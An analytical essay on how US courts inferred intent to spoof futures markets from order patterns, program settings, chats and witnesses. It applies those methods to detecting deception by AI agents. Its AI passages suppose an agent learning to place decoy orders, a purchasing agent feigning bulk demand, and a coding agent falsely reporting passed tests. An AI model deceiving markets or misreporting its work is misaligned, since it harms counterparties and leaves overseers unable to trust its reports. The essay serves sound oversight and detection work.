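# Inferring deceptive intent in AI agents: what the law on market spoofing shows

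## What spoofing is, and what has to be proved

Spoofing is a form of market manipulation. A trader tries to mislead other traders about supply or demand by placing orders on an exchange with the intent to cancel them, and profits when the price moves in response. The United States banned the practice by name in 2010. Between 2017 and 2025, one federal court decided four appeals involving eight convicted traders. Most of them disputed their intent, which juries inferred largely from patterns of orders and cancellations.

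People who build and supervise AI systems have to make a similar inference. A system that trades, negotiates or runs code leaves a log of its actions, and someone reading the log may want to know whether the system intended to deceive anyone. The spoofing cases are useful because lawyers and judges had to work through that kind of inference in detail, using data, against opponents who had a strong incentive to find flaws in it.

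### The order book

The cases concern futures. A futures contract is a binding agreement to buy or sell a set amount of a commodity at an agreed price on an agreed future date. Traders buy and sell these contracts on electronic exchanges such as Globex, the platform of the Chicago exchange operator CME Group. They enter bids to buy and offers to sell, each with a price and a number of contracts. When the exchange matches a bid with an offer, the orders "fill". Unmatched orders wait in the order book, a live list that shows other traders the prices and sizes of orders but not who placed them.

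Traders can cancel an order, or the unfilled part of it, at any time. They often do so for ordinary reasons, such as a client changing their mind or news changing the outlook.

A waiting order can move the price without trading. Other traders watch the order book to judge how much buying and selling is on the way. Large sell orders suggest plentiful supply, so buyers lower their bids and sellers hurry to sell. A government expert, whose testimony is described in the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Chanu* (2022), said that the larger the visible buy order, the larger the typical rise in price. Honest traders with a lot to buy or sell therefore have a reason to hide the size of their orders, and the exchange lets them do so with an "iceberg" order, which shows only part of the total. Someone buying a thousand contracts can display a hundred, and when those fill, the next hundred appear.

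### The four steps of a spoof

The Seventh Circuit is the federal appeals court for the region that includes Chicago, which is why so many of these cases ended up there. In *United States v. Smith* (2025), an appeal by three precious-metals traders who had worked at JPMorgan, the court broke a typical spoof into four steps. The prices below come from an example in its earlier decision, *United States v. Michael Coscia* (2017), in which corn futures stand at $3.05 a bushel and the spoofer wants to buy at $3.00.

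1. The trader places a genuine order, a small bid at $3.00. Nobody will sell at that price yet. This order is often an iceberg.
2. The trader places spoof orders on the other side of the market: large, fully visible offers to sell at $3.04, then $3.03, and so on down.
3. Other traders see what looks like a crowd of sellers. The price drops to $3.00 and the genuine order fills.
4. The trader cancels the spoof orders before anyone trades against them.

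The spoofer can then reverse the scheme, placing a small offer to sell at $3.10 and large bids climbing from $3.00, and sell the same corn for ten cents more than they paid.

Spoof orders are real while they sit in the book. If another trader accepts the large offer at $3.03, the spoofer must sell a great deal of corn at a price they never wanted, so spoofers hurry to cancel. Michael Coscia, a high-frequency trader, had a program that withdrew his large orders within fractions of a second. The bank traders in *Chanu* and *Smith* cancelled their orders by hand and left them exposed for longer, but juries convicted them as well as Coscia.

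The exchange's records show orders being placed, filled and cancelled, but not whether the trader ever wanted the large orders to trade. An honest trader who places a small bid and a large offer, then changes their mind and cancels the offer, can leave the same records.

### The ban, and the charges that go with it

Congress banned spoofing in the Dodd-Frank Act, its overhaul of financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. The ban, at 7 U.S.C. 6c(a)(5)(C), covers any trading, practice or conduct on a regulated exchange that is spoofing, or that "is of the character of, or is commonly known to the trade as" spoofing. The statute defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or ...".

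Traders on an exchange make bids and offers all day, and only the intent to cancel them makes this a crime. Coscia argued that this left the ban too vague to enforce fairly. The Seventh Circuit disagreed, reasoning that the intent requirement limits prosecutors to charging people who they believe a jury will find meant to cancel.

Knowingly breaking the spoofing ban is a felony. Under 7 U.S.C. 13(a)(2), it carries up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The same provision covers manipulating a commodity price or attempting to. Prosecutors usually add charges of wire fraud, which covers any scheme to defraud that uses interstate communications, and commodities fraud, its counterpart for futures. Gregg Smith and Michael Nowak, two of the JPMorgan traders, faced all four charges. James Vorley and Cedric Chanu of Deutsche Bank faced only wire fraud and conspiracy to commit it.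 Some of their trading predated July 2011, when the ban took effect, and prosecutors have ten years to bring a charge of wire fraud that affects a bank, compared with five for spoofing.

The prosecution must prove that the trader had what the Seventh Circuit in *Coscia* called a "present intent to cancel" when placing the order. A trader who places a bid meaning to withdraw it has therefore spoofed even if somebody fills it first, but one who bids in earnest and withdraws the bid half a second later has not. Smith and Nowak argued that their intent was only conditional, since they had meant to cancel only if their genuine orders filled. The Seventh Circuit rejected this argument because waiting for the genuine order to fill is "the whole point of spoofing". With a lawful conditional order, the trader wants the order to trade once the condition arises.

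In *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013), the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, interpreted the ban on spoofing as requiring "some degree of intent, or scienter, beyond recklessness". Scienter means a guilty state of mind. This is a high standard, because recklessness already means conduct so far from ordinary care that it is hard to believe the person was unaware of what they were doing. Careless or accidental trading is not spoofing, and neither is cancelling an order as part of a good-faith attempt to trade. Two neighbouring bans in the same paragraph of the statute require less. Reckless disregard is enough to violate the ban on disrupting a market's closing period, and the ban on trading through a better available price requires no guilty state of mind.

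The CFTC said it would distinguish spoofing from lawful trading by weighing the market context, the person's pattern of trading, including how the orders filled, and any other relevant facts. A partial fill does not automatically clear a trader. The agency also does not require a pattern, because a single order placed with the forbidden intent breaks the law. This is sound as a definition, but it is hard to see how anyone would prove a case about a single order from trading data alone.

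The Futures Industry Association asked the CFTC to require an intent to manipulate, arguing that without this requirement many legitimate practices would be "objectively indistinguishable" from the banned conduct. The CFTC refused and said that the statute contains no such requirement. In *Smith*, the Seventh Circuit later said the key question was whether the trader meant to cancel *in order to manipulate the market*. The two readings give the same result in these prosecutions, because each defendant had a genuine order on the other side that stood to gain. They could give different results for a trading system that cancels habitually and has no visible scheme to move the price.

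### How an order can deceive without a false statement

In *United States v. Vorley* (2019), Vorley and Chanu, who were accused of spoofing, raised a defence that seems strong at first. They told the trial judge in the Northern District of Illinois that wire fraud requires a false statement and that their orders contained none. An order, they argued, states only that the trader will deal at a given price if someone accepts before the trader withdraws it. They said this was true of every order they placed, and that they completed the trade whenever someone accepted in time.

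Judge John Tharp disagreed on the law. Fraud also covers implied misrepresentations and the concealment of important facts, so the prosecution did not need to prove an outright lie. He held that whether an order implies anything about the trader's plans was a question of fact for the trial.

The jury convicted both men on some of the wire fraud counts, and the Seventh Circuit upheld the verdicts. The court reasoned that placing an order signals an intent to buy or sell, even though it doesn't certify that the order will never be cancelled, so a trader who hides a plan to cancel is telling a "half-truth". Under a test the court took from older fraud cases, a half-truth is fraud if whoever tells it intends to benefit at others' expense by getting them to believe something false and act on it.

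A year later, in *USA v. John Pacilio* (2023), the Seventh Circuit ruled on an appeal by two former Bank of America traders. The court said the misrepresentation lay in the gap between "the public perception of the intent to trade and the private intent to cancel". *Smith* repeated the formula in 2025 and added that a spoofer deceives people through the market as a whole and never addresses the victims directly, which makes spoofing more like securities fraud than a lie told in a negotiation.

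This theory depends on other people taking orders to be sincere. To prove that they do, prosecutors in *Pacilio* called witnesses from CME, who testified that the exchange expected every order to be "bona fide". But the evidence had weaknesses. CME's Rule 432, in force since 1989, forbids manipulation without mentioning spoofing, and a colleague who admitted to spoofing alongside the defendants could not recall any exchange rule against it.

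The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas and its neighbours, had been more lenient in a similar case. In 2011 it upheld the dismissal of charges against propane traders accused of using multiple bids to fake strong demand. The trial judge had reasoned that bids the traders were willing to honour could not mislead anyone. The Seventh Circuit distinguished the case because those traders had not taken steps to avoid trading on their large orders, whereas spoofers do. A trading record can contain at least some signs of such steps.

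In an ordinary fraud case, a jury can compare the statement with the facts. If a seller said a car had never crashed, repair bills can prove that it had. A spoofer misrepresents only their own intention, so proving the falsehood means proving the intent. On this theory, a trader who had no plan to cancel did not lie, however badly everyone else misread the order book.

### Standards of proof, and what an upheld verdict means

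In a criminal case, the prosecution must prove intent beyond reasonable doubt. In most civil cases, the claim must only be shown to be more likely true than not. The CFTC can bring civil cases, so the same trading record may be enough for a civil penalty but too weak for a prison sentence.

Under either standard, the proof is mostly circumstantial, meaning that a jury infers the state of mind from other facts instead of relying on an admission. Judges accept this because direct evidence of what someone was thinking is usually hard or impossible to get, as the Seventh Circuit observed in *Coscia*, and a rule requiring it would let nearly everyone off. The court conceded in the same opinion that no single piece of evidence necessarily establishes spoofing, and it relied on the pieces taken together. The difficulty of getting direct evidence is a fair reason to admit circumstantial evidence,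 but it does not show how often the resulting inference is wrong.

Smith and Nowak argued on appeal that the evidence fitted innocence just as well as guilt. The Seventh Circuit replied that they had been free to make that argument to the jury, and that jurors do not have to believe an innocent explanation merely because one exists.

Appeal judges view the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution, without reweighing it, and uphold the verdict if *any* rational jury could have found guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The Seventh Circuit in *Pacilio* described the defendant's burden as "nearly insurmountable", and challenges to a finding of intent are especially unlikely to succeed. An upheld conviction therefore shows that the evidence was enough for a rational jury to infer intent, but the inference may still be wrong, and a second jury might not have drawn it.

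Juries seem to have found it hard to infer intent. The jurors who tried Smith and Nowak deliberated for a week and reported a deadlock before they convicted. Those who tried Vorley and Chanu took four days and sent several deadlock notes. John Pacilio's jury found him guilty of fraud by spoofing but acquitted him of spoofing itself. Jurors give no reasons, so that split could reflect doubts about his intent, or only about the particular orders in the spoofing count. The published appeals are also a skewed sample, because US prosecutors cannot appeal an acquittal and so the appeals leave out cases where a jury saw a similar pattern and was not persuaded.

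### From traders to AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal, such as trading, running code or using websites. It leaves a record as a trader does, and often a fuller one. Coscia commissioned his trading program from a programmer, who could testify about what Coscia had asked for. Many AI agents instead act on a learned policy, which is a rule for choosing actions that training produced and nobody wrote by hand. If training produces a policy that places large orders and cancels them, nobody may have asked for a decoy.

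Deception means causing a false belief in another party because that belief serves the deceiver's ends. This definition is close to the half-truth test in *Chanu* and does not require that anyone lose money. The difficulty is in the word "because", since proving deception requires showing that the false belief helps to explain the action. A trader whose sincere order happens to mislead the market has not deceived anyone, and neither has an agent that confuses people by accident.

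Jurors could assume that Smith and Nowak had ordinary human motives, and ask which motive best explained their orders. That assumption is not justified for a learned policy. Its log might show the same large orders, cancellations and profit on the other side of the market, but it is unclear what that record could prove.

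## Trading records: patterns of placing and cancelling orders

Michael Coscia's trial in October 2015 dealt with about ten weeks of his trading in 2011. Jurors could learn how many of his large orders traded and how long those orders stayed open, and could compare these figures with those for his small orders and for other traders. Prosecutors and regulators later used the same kinds of measures in cases against people who traded by hand.

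### One round of copper trading

When the Seventh Circuit upheld Coscia's conviction in 2017, it described one round of his trading in copper futures. The prices below are in the exchange's units, where the smallest price change, called a tick, is 5.

1. Coscia offered to sell five contracts at 32755, which was above the market price.
2. His program placed large bids at 32740, then 32745, then 32750. Demand seemed to be growing, the price rose, and his five contracts sold at 32755.
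3. He bid for five contracts at 32750, just below the price he had created.
4. The program placed large offers at 32770 and then 32765, for 184 contracts in all. The price fell, he bought his five contracts at 32750, and the program cancelled the large offers at once.

The whole round took about two-thirds of a second. He had shown the market 184 contracts for sale in order to buy five. A tick in copper is worth $12.50 a contract, so the round made him $62.50. The program repeated such rounds tens of thousands of times, placed more than 450,000 large orders, and earned $1.4 million, or about $3 per large order.

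One round proves very little, so the prosecution needed figures for the whole ten weeks.

### How Coscia's orders compared

| Measure | Coscia's figure | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Large orders that filled, Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 0.08% | 35.61% of his own small orders |
| Large orders that filled, Intercontinental Exchange | 0.5% | about 52% of his own small orders |
| Large orders open for more than one second | 0.57% | 65% for other high-frequency traders |
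| Order-to-trade ratio | 1,592% | 91% to 264% for other market participants |
| Share of all cancellations in Brent oil futures, Intercontinental Exchange | 96% | 4% for everyone else together |

The order-to-trade ratio is the average size of a trader's orders divided by the average size of their completed trades. Coscia's average order was about sixteen times the size of his average trade, so he offered to buy or sell far more than he actually traded.

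The Brent figure is probably the least useful, though it sounds the most dramatic. A trader who places nearly all the orders in a market will also make nearly all the cancellations, whatever they intend, and the opinion does not give Coscia's share of the orders. Prosecutors also charged him only for his trading on the Chicago exchange, although jurors heard a good deal about the other exchange.

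A high cancellation rate would not have helped jurors much either. Coscia argued that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, and that nothing tangible distinguished his intentions from theirs. If that figure is right, a court that inferred guilt from cancellations alone would have to convict high-frequency traders in general.

The difference between Coscia's own large and small orders was harder to explain innocently. John Redman, a compliance director at the Intercontinental Exchange, testified that most traders place orders of roughly the same size, so "there's just one order size in use" and one cancellation rate. Coscia used two sizes and cancelled them at different rates, and his small orders on that exchange were about a hundred times more likely to be filled than his large ones. Fast-moving prices, quick software or a nervous temperament can explain why a trader cancels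 a lot, but they should affect small orders as well. An innocent explanation has to account for why he withdrew the large orders in particular.

Coscia said at trial that he cancelled the large orders because doing so carried less risk. That explains the cancellations, but not why he kept placing orders he thought too risky to let trade, unless they were useful to him in some other way.

There are two reasons to be careful with these numbers. First, orders priced further from the market fill less often for every trader, and in the copper example the large offers were three or four ticks above the price at which Coscia was buying. A fairer test would compare large and small orders at similar prices, but the opinion doesn't report one. Second, the statistics overlap. An order that disappears within a second has little time to fill, and if most orders are large while most trades are small, the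 order-to-trade ratio has to be high. The Seventh Circuit relied on the evidence as a whole, but three of these measures largely reflect the fact that Coscia withdrew his large orders almost immediately.

### The same gap in trading by hand

Smith and Nowak, the JPMorgan traders, placed their orders by hand, so there was no program to examine. The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Smith* (2025) describes finance expert Kumar Venkataraman's testimony about 100 trading episodes. In those episodes, Smith's spoof orders had a fill ratio of 0.18%, compared with 79.11% for his genuine orders. Nowak's figures were 0.22% and 90.11%.

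These ratios count contracts, while Coscia's percentages count orders, so they are not strictly comparable, but the gaps are similar in size. For each of the three men, orders on one side filled more than 400 times as often as orders on the other.

Smith and Nowak disputed what their trading showed about their intent, but did not seriously dispute that it looked like the four steps of a spoof. Venkataraman answered that the pattern had no "economically rational" purpose if they had meant the large orders to trade.

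If Smith wanted to trade his large orders, his method was failing almost completely, because only about two contracts in every thousand traded. A trader with that aim would presumably have left the orders open for longer, offered a better price, or used iceberg orders to avoid alarming other traders with their size. Smith and Nowak instead used the same strategy "again and again", as Venkataraman put it. Repeating it makes more sense if they aimed to move the price and fill their genuine orders, because the method worked well for that.

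This depends on the traders being competent and wanting to make money, which is easy to accept about senior staff on a bank's trading desk. It also depends on the expert having considered every other purpose the orders might have served. That is harder to check, because an expert's failure to think of a lawful purpose is evidence, but not proof, that none exists.

The opinion also does not explain who chose the 100 episodes or how. If someone chose them *because* the trader had cancelled a large order opposite a small one that filled, the fill ratios would be lopsided even for an innocent trader. The court did say that the defendants' broader trading showed the same pattern, which reduces this concern, but the opinion gives no figures for it.

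### Oystacher and the change-of-mind test

A civil case shows much more fully how an expert can test for spoofing and how the other side can respond. The CFTC sued Igor Oystacher, who traded futures by hand with a computer mouse, and his firm, 3Red Trading. In 2016 it asked a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois to restrict his trading before the trial. *U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Oystacher et al* is her 99-page decision on that request.

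The CFTC alleged that Oystacher used a different sequence from Coscia's. He would place large, visible bids and let other traders add theirs at the same price. He would then enter an order to sell at that price. A software feature that stops traders from trading with themselves would automatically cancel his bids, and his sell order would trade against the other traders' bids. He could reverse the sequence to buy. The cancellation and the new order usually came within a thousandth of a second of each other, too fast for anyone to react. The opinion calls this sequence a "flip".

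Hendrik Bessembinder, a finance professor whom the CFTC hired, studied 85,110 of Oystacher's orders on 62 days in six markets. He compared two explanations. If Oystacher had meant to trade and kept changing his mind, something unexpected must have happened each time. He could not have prepared for it, so his orders just before a flip should show no particular pattern. If he was spoofing, he should have added orders beforehand on the side he was about to cancel.

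Bessembinder found that as a flip approached, Oystacher entered orders faster on the side he was about to cancel. In crude oil, the rate rose from about 17 contracts a second five seconds before the flip to about 74 in the final second. He also made those orders easy to see. In crude oil, 5.82% of the orders he cancelled in flips were icebergs, which display only part of their size, compared with 94.03% of the orders that replaced them and 13.63% of his orders at other times.

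Other traders rarely flipped. In most of the markets, about 99% of accounts never did. In S&P 500 futures during December 2013 and January 2014, Oystacher cancelled 1,671,304 contracts in flips, and everyone else combined cancelled 387,034. Bessembinder described Oystacher's reliance on flips as unique among thousands of traders, which seems a little strong, because in June 2013 flips produced 33.2% of Oystacher's trades in that market and 27.9% of another trader's.

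Some of the other figures are weaker evidence than the iceberg comparison. On average, only 4.03% of a crude oil order that Oystacher cancelled in a flip had traded, compared with 36.52% for orders outside flips. A flip begins with a cancellation, so the first figure was bound to be low. Bessembinder also chose the 5,296 charged orders from 28,642 cancelled orders, keeping those that Oystacher had cancelled within a second, left fully visible, placed at an existing price, and made large enough to at least double the quantity already waiting. The opinion notes that the charged orders lasted less than a second on average, but the selection guaranteed this. The iceberg comparison covers all the flips, and the definition of a flip doesn't depend on whether an order is visible.

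The test also assumes that a trader changes their mind because of an outside surprise. A trader who bids sincerely but loses confidence after seeing the market react to the bid would also build up orders before cancelling. It is hard to believe that this happened thousands of times within a second, but the test doesn't rule it out.

### What the defence said, and what the judge decided

The defence called Daniel Fischel, an emeritus professor of law and business at the University of Chicago, who accused Bessembinder of three kinds of bias.

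Fischel's first complaint was that Bessembinder explained away results that didn't fit. One real example was in Treasury note futures in February 2016, where the rush of orders in the final second had disappeared. Bessembinder widened his window to thirty seconds, counted only the contracts visible to other traders, and found a slower build-up. He concluded that Oystacher had slowed the strategy down. This is plausible, since several exchanges had investigated Oystacher by then and he had reason to be careful. But the second result is weaker evidence because Bessembinder changed the window after the original test found no rush. He replied that he had reached his conclusions only after seeing the data, which doesn't really answer the complaint.

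The second objection was to the choice of days, which came mostly from other firms' complaints and a CFTC investigator's work. One of those firms, Citadel, had found its examples with a program called the Pull-Swipe Detector, which searched for large cancellations followed immediately by a trade on the other side. Days found this way will contain flips. Bessembinder said there was no bias as long as nobody drew conclusions about other days. He was right, but this means the study cannot be used to show how Oystacher usually traded.

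Fischel also argued that a pattern in the averages need not hold for each order. Bessembinder agreed that averages could not establish the facts of every event, but said the overall pattern affects how likely it is that any one event was spoofing. That seems fair, but the ban applies to individual orders, and the CFTC had charged Oystacher over thousands of them.

The defence also questioned the complaining firms' motives, calling their affidavits self-serving, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. One witness was a whistleblower who stood to gain financially if Oystacher lost, and the judge said she had kept this in mind.

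Judge Amy St. Eve found Bessembinder's results persuasive. She thought Fischel had looked at each factor alone and often ignored how they worked together. She still refused the injunction, because the CFTC also had to show that future violations were reasonably likely. 3Red's compliance officer had already imposed two controls that worked the same way whatever Oystacher intended. One limited the size he could display at any one price to 10% of the average at nearby prices. The other imposed a one-second delay between his automatic cancellations and the opposite order. The judge ordered Oystacher to keep these controls and to trade in only two markets until the trial, which was about six months away.

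She made no formal finding that he had spoofed. In August 2016 the Northern District of Illinois ruled that the case could proceed on the alleged trading pattern, without direct evidence of intent. The case never reached a verdict. The CFTC's *Federal Court Orders Chicago Trader Igor B. Oystacher and 3Red Trading LLC* (2016) announced a consent order, which both sides accept, with a $2.5 million penalty. The consent order found that Oystacher had never intended to fill the orders he cancelled, but no jury had weighed the expert evidence behind that finding.

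### How the inference works, and where it can fail

In all three cases, the argument from trading data to intent combines several kinds of fact, and each deals with a different innocent explanation.

Asymmetry is evidence against the explanation that a trader cancels orders out of general habit. Somebody who cancels everything quickly may just be a fast trader, but Coscia, Smith, Nowak and Oystacher treated the orders on one side quite differently from those on the other. Repetition makes accident unlikely. The disciplinary committee of Eurex, a German exchange that fined Oystacher, accepted that even an experienced trader can misjudge the market, but did not believe that he had made as many misjudgements as cancellations. Timing connects each cancellation to the trader's own genuine order, where news or a change in the wider market might otherwise explain it. Benefit supplies a motive to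 mislead, which a low fill ratio alone cannot show, because a trader might not want an order to trade and still have no wish to mislead anyone. Finally, comparison with other traders suggests that the same business can be done without this behaviour.

The value of comparing a trader with others depends on who the others are. Redman said Coscia was "the only person we looked at" with such different cancellation rates for small and large orders, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many people the exchange looked at and what kind of trading they did. Any high-frequency trader would look unusual compared with a pension fund. The best comparison group would be traders who have the same speed and strategy but don't place decoy orders, and investigators can't identify them without first deciding who is spoofing.

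Coscia later challenged the comparison. In the Seventh Circuit's *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2021), he sought a new trial partly because prosecutors had since indicted other traders for similar conduct, which he said undercut the government's description of him as unique. He also alleged errors in the trading data, which the Illinois State Bar Association's *U.S. v. Coscia* describes as affecting one summary exhibit. The court upheld the denial of a new trial. The later indictments show that he was less unusual than jurors may have thought, but they do little to show that he was innocent, since prosecutors accused those traders of spoofing too.

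Even with a perfect comparison group, order data cannot directly distinguish a plan to cancel from a rapid and regular change of mind. They also cannot directly distinguish a trader who sets out to mislead people from one who has noticed that something works and keeps doing it. Coscia told the CFTC, in a deposition before his trial, that years of watching the screen had taught him that more trading happened when one side of the market was larger than the other. The jury convicted him, but it had also heard from the programmer who built his software, so the verdict does not show whether it would have convicted him on the statistics alone. Statistics do not always persuade jurors. A jury acquitted Andre Flotron, a former UBS trader whose lawyer had called the case "prosecution by statistics", according to Law360's *Ex-UBS Trader Acquitted Of Spoofing Scheme*.

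### Applying the measures to an AI agent

An investigator could calculate most of these measures for an AI trading agent from its action log alone. If the log records each order's size, side, price, visibility and times, it shows the fill ratios for large and small orders, the order-to-trade ratio, how long orders stayed open, how often the agent used iceberg orders, whether it built up orders on one side before cancelling them, and what it gained on the other side. Calculating the agent's share of all cancellations and its effect on the price would require the exchange's data.

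For other agents, the investigator would first need to find something that works like an order, meaning a visible commitment that other people act on and that the agent can withdraw. For example, a purchasing agent might ask suppliers to quote for 10,000 units, get a bulk price, buy 50 units at that price and withdraw the rest. The investigator could compare how often it completes large and small requests, and check whether the withdrawals come just after it gets the discount. Many kinds of deception don't involve a commitment that can be withdrawn. If a coding agent reports that its tests passed when they failed, it makes more sense to compare the report with the test log.

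The first comparison should be with the agent's own behaviour, as it was with Coscia's small orders. Comparing the agent with other traders is harder. Human traders work at different speeds, so an agent could look strange beside them for innocent reasons. Copies of the same model would be a worse comparison, because if the model has learned to spoof, all the copies will do it and each will look normal beside the rest. Agents trained differently for the same job would make a better comparison group, as would versions of the model from earlier in its training.

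An investigator can also rerun the agent in the same simulated market without its genuine order, which was impossible with Coscia or Smith. If the agent still places and cancels the large orders, they probably weren't there to help the genuine one. If it stops, it was placing them only when it had something to gain. That is better evidence of the orders' purpose than a fill ratio, but the agent may have learned only that large orders come before profits, without representing what other traders will believe.

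## Program designs, messages and witnesses

A jury that has only order data must infer a trader's intent from the trading itself. In most of the spoofing trials, prosecutors also presented software the trader had commissioned, messages written at the time, or testimony from people who had worked alongside the trader. Such evidence helped convict Coscia, Smith and Nowak, but prosecutors had similar evidence in two cases they lost.

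### Coscia's cancellation rules

Coscia commissioned two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader, from the programmer Jeremiah Park. Park testified that Coscia wanted something that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market. Park took this to mean that Coscia wanted to "get a reaction from the other algorithms".

In its 2017 opinion, the Seventh Circuit listed three circumstances in which the programs cancelled the large orders:

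1. A set time had passed, usually a matter of milliseconds.
2. Another trader had filled part of the large orders.
3. The small orders on the other side had filled completely.

Elsewhere the opinion describes the second trigger slightly differently, as the filling of a single large order. Under either description, the programs withdrew the large orders because those orders had started to trade.

The court said these settings "clearly indicate an intent to cancel". Whether an order is spoofing depends on what the trader intended when placing it, and a trader who cancels later can always claim to have changed their mind. The settings were such strong evidence because they served as a written plan, in which Coscia had fixed the conditions for cancelling before his software placed its first order.

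Some of the rules were stronger evidence of deceptive intent than others. A fast trader might put a time limit on an order for ordinary reasons, and someone who wants to either buy or sell, but not both, might cancel one order when the other fills. The second rule, which cancelled an order after a partial fill, is much harder to explain. A trader who really wants to sell fifty contracts has no obvious reason to withdraw the offer because somebody has bought the first five. A partial fill might mean that a better-informed trader is buying, but that risk applies to small orders too, and Coscia set no such rule for those.

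The CFTC pressed him on this difference in a deposition before his trial. "That's just how it was programmed," he replied, adding that he didn't give it much thought beyond that. This was a poor answer because he had commissioned the program himself. At trial he said that his reason was lower risk and that he should have explained it more fully. His lawyer told the jury that the orders were real and "tradeable", which was true but didn't explain why his client had paid for software that kept them from trading.

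Coscia also compared his orders to "fill-or-kill" orders, which are lawful and which the exchange cancels unless they trade in full immediately. His large orders, however, were cancelled when they began to trade. The court answered that traders design fill-or-kill orders to trade under certain conditions, whereas he had designed his to avoid trading.

Park was recalling conversations from about four years earlier, and the word "decoy" depends on his memory. The trading records supported the rest of his account, since the large orders almost never filled. The program's rules mainly prove that Coscia meant to cancel those orders. But the fraud charges required an intent to deceive, and Park's testimony about a decoy was evidence of that because it gave the jury a reason why Coscia had placed the orders at all.

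### What colleagues heard at JPMorgan

Smith and Nowak had used no such program. Prosecutors called three former colleagues to testify against them, all of whom had admitted to spoofing and were cooperating with the authorities. The Seventh Circuit summarised their testimony in 2025.

John Edmonds had sat next to both men in New York. He said they spoofed at least several times a day and had taught him to do it. Smith once told him that "size moves the market", and complained that other traders were "fucking hitting me" when they filled his spoof orders. Edmonds heard Smith tell a colleague, "There goes the business," after JPMorgan's compliance staff warned the traders to stop spoofing because regulators were looking into it.

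Christian Trunz, who described Smith as his mentor, once saw him throw his glasses against the screen when a spoof order was filled. Corey Flaum had worked beside Smith at Bear Stearns, the bank that JPMorgan took over in 2008, and called Smith's trading episodes "carbon copies" of his own spoofing.

The anger is evidence of intent that a fill ratio cannot provide. Large orders may rarely trade because of bad luck, but a trader who loses his temper when one *does* trade probably didn't want it to. The anger is still not conclusive, because honest traders also swear when somebody accepts their bid just before the price falls. The claim that the orders in question were spoof orders also came from Edmonds and Trunz's testimony to the jury, and the defence disputed it.

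Prosecutors also had chat messages in which the defendants and their coworkers discussed the orders they wanted to fill. They matched these with data showing that, at the same time, the defendants were placing large orders on the other side of the market and quickly cancelling them. Without the messages, an investigator has to infer which order was genuine from the fills and cancellations, and then use the same fills and cancellations to prove the spoof. A message saying that the trader wants to sell identifies the sell order as the genuine one without relying on that data.

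In a chat, Trunz told a salesperson that Smith was "bidding up on the futures trying to get some off", which seems to mean that Smith was bidding to buy because he wanted to sell. Trunz wrote this during an ordinary working day, so it is better evidence than the same statement made years later to help a prosecutor.

Nowak's best-known remark is more ambiguous. Trunz testified that Nowak coached him before a compliance review by saying, "Remember, every order we placed, we intended to trade." Taken literally, this is a claim of innocence. To Trunz it sounded like an instruction to lie, because he knew he had placed orders he did not intend to trade. A juror who distrusted Trunz could have taken it as a manager's reminder of the truth.

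There was reason to distrust all three witnesses, who had confessed to crimes and had an interest in pleasing the government. They gave opinions as well as memories. They looked at charts of particular trading episodes and said that Smith and Nowak had not intended to trade. The court allowed this because the witnesses were drawing on their own experience. Their reasoning was roughly that the orders looked like ones they had placed when spoofing. That is persuasive coming from Edmonds, who said he had learned the method from the defendants. But if an honest trader can produce the same pattern, a juror can't tell from a witness's own guilt how often that happens.

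Smith and Nowak argued on appeal that all of this was still circumstantial, and the court did not say otherwise.

### A trader who admitted it

Christopher Jordan, the third JPMorgan trader in that appeal, did provide direct evidence. In 2018 he told an FBI agent, Jonathan Luca, that he had placed small iceberg orders on one side of the market and larger visible orders on the other, and that he intended to cancel the larger ones. He said he did this "to mislead the market", to outperform the trading algorithms and to get the best prices for his boss.

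In a sworn deposition to the CFTC eight years earlier, in 2010, Jordan had said instead that he never placed an order he didn't intend to trade, and that he cancelled only when he changed his mind or had made an error. Bessembinder tested the same innocent explanation in Oystacher's orders. If Jordan's later account is right, his sworn testimony was false. His admission is more believable than his denial because it exposed him to prosecution.

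The government tried Jordan separately, for wire fraud. He conceded that he had spoofed but said that he lacked the criminal intent for fraud. He wanted the jury to hear that he had told Luca he "did not think what he was doing was wrong", but the trial judge excluded the statement, and the Seventh Circuit agreed. A mistake about the law is no defence to wire fraud, so it did not matter whether Jordan knew that spoofing was illegal or, as he put it, wrong. When jurors asked what "knowingly" meant, the judge told them that Jordan did not have to be aware of whether his conduct broke federal law, and they convicted him.

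Jordan may well have been sincere. The trading at issue ended in August 2010, only a month after Congress passed the ban, and neither JPMorgan's policies nor those of Credit Suisse, his next employer, had mentioned spoofing by name. Under the ruling, a court considers whether a trader meant to mislead people but not whether the trader thought this was forbidden.

For an AI agent, too, intending to deceive is different from knowing that the conduct is prohibited. An agent that places decoy orders as a normal trading tactic could be deceiving people even if nothing suggests that it classes them as misconduct. Reciting the rule against spoofing shows only that an agent has that information, and it might still intend its large orders to be filled.

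### Why Flotron's acquittal is hard to interpret

The acquittal of Andre Flotron, a former UBS trader, is weak evidence that jurors will not convict on order data, because the jury was deciding a different question.

In *Breaking Down The 2nd Criminal Spoofing Trial*, the lawyers Histed, Martinez and Bond (2018) explain how the case against Flotron narrowed. Clifford Histed had earlier supervised the investigation and indictment of Coscia. In January 2018, a Connecticut grand jury charged Flotron with conspiracy and six individual offences. The six offences concerned trades in 2012 and 2013, after he had left the United States, and according to the indictment they took place in northern Illinois. A Connecticut court could not try them unless Flotron agreed, and he did not. The judge dismissed those six charges and refused to let the government bring them again elsewhere.

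The only charge left was conspiracy to commit commodities fraud. Prosecutors had to prove that Flotron had knowingly agreed with at least one other person to commit fraud. Even if jurors were certain that he had spoofed on his own, they would have had to acquit him.

The prosecutor, Robert Zink, nevertheless argued that nothing proved Flotron's conduct and knowledge better than his own trades. "The pattern speaks for itself," he said of several hundred examples. Flotron's lawyer, Marc Mukasey, called this "prosecution by statistics" and accused the government of picking a few hundred trades out of hundreds of thousands.

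Both slogans leave out much of the trial. Histed and colleagues write that the government also had chat messages, emails and two cooperating witnesses. Mike Chan and Sergio Soler, who had worked with Flotron at UBS, testified in return for non-prosecution agreements. According to Mukasey, neither said that he had agreed with Flotron to commit fraud, and prosecutors hadn't asked them whether they had conspired with him.

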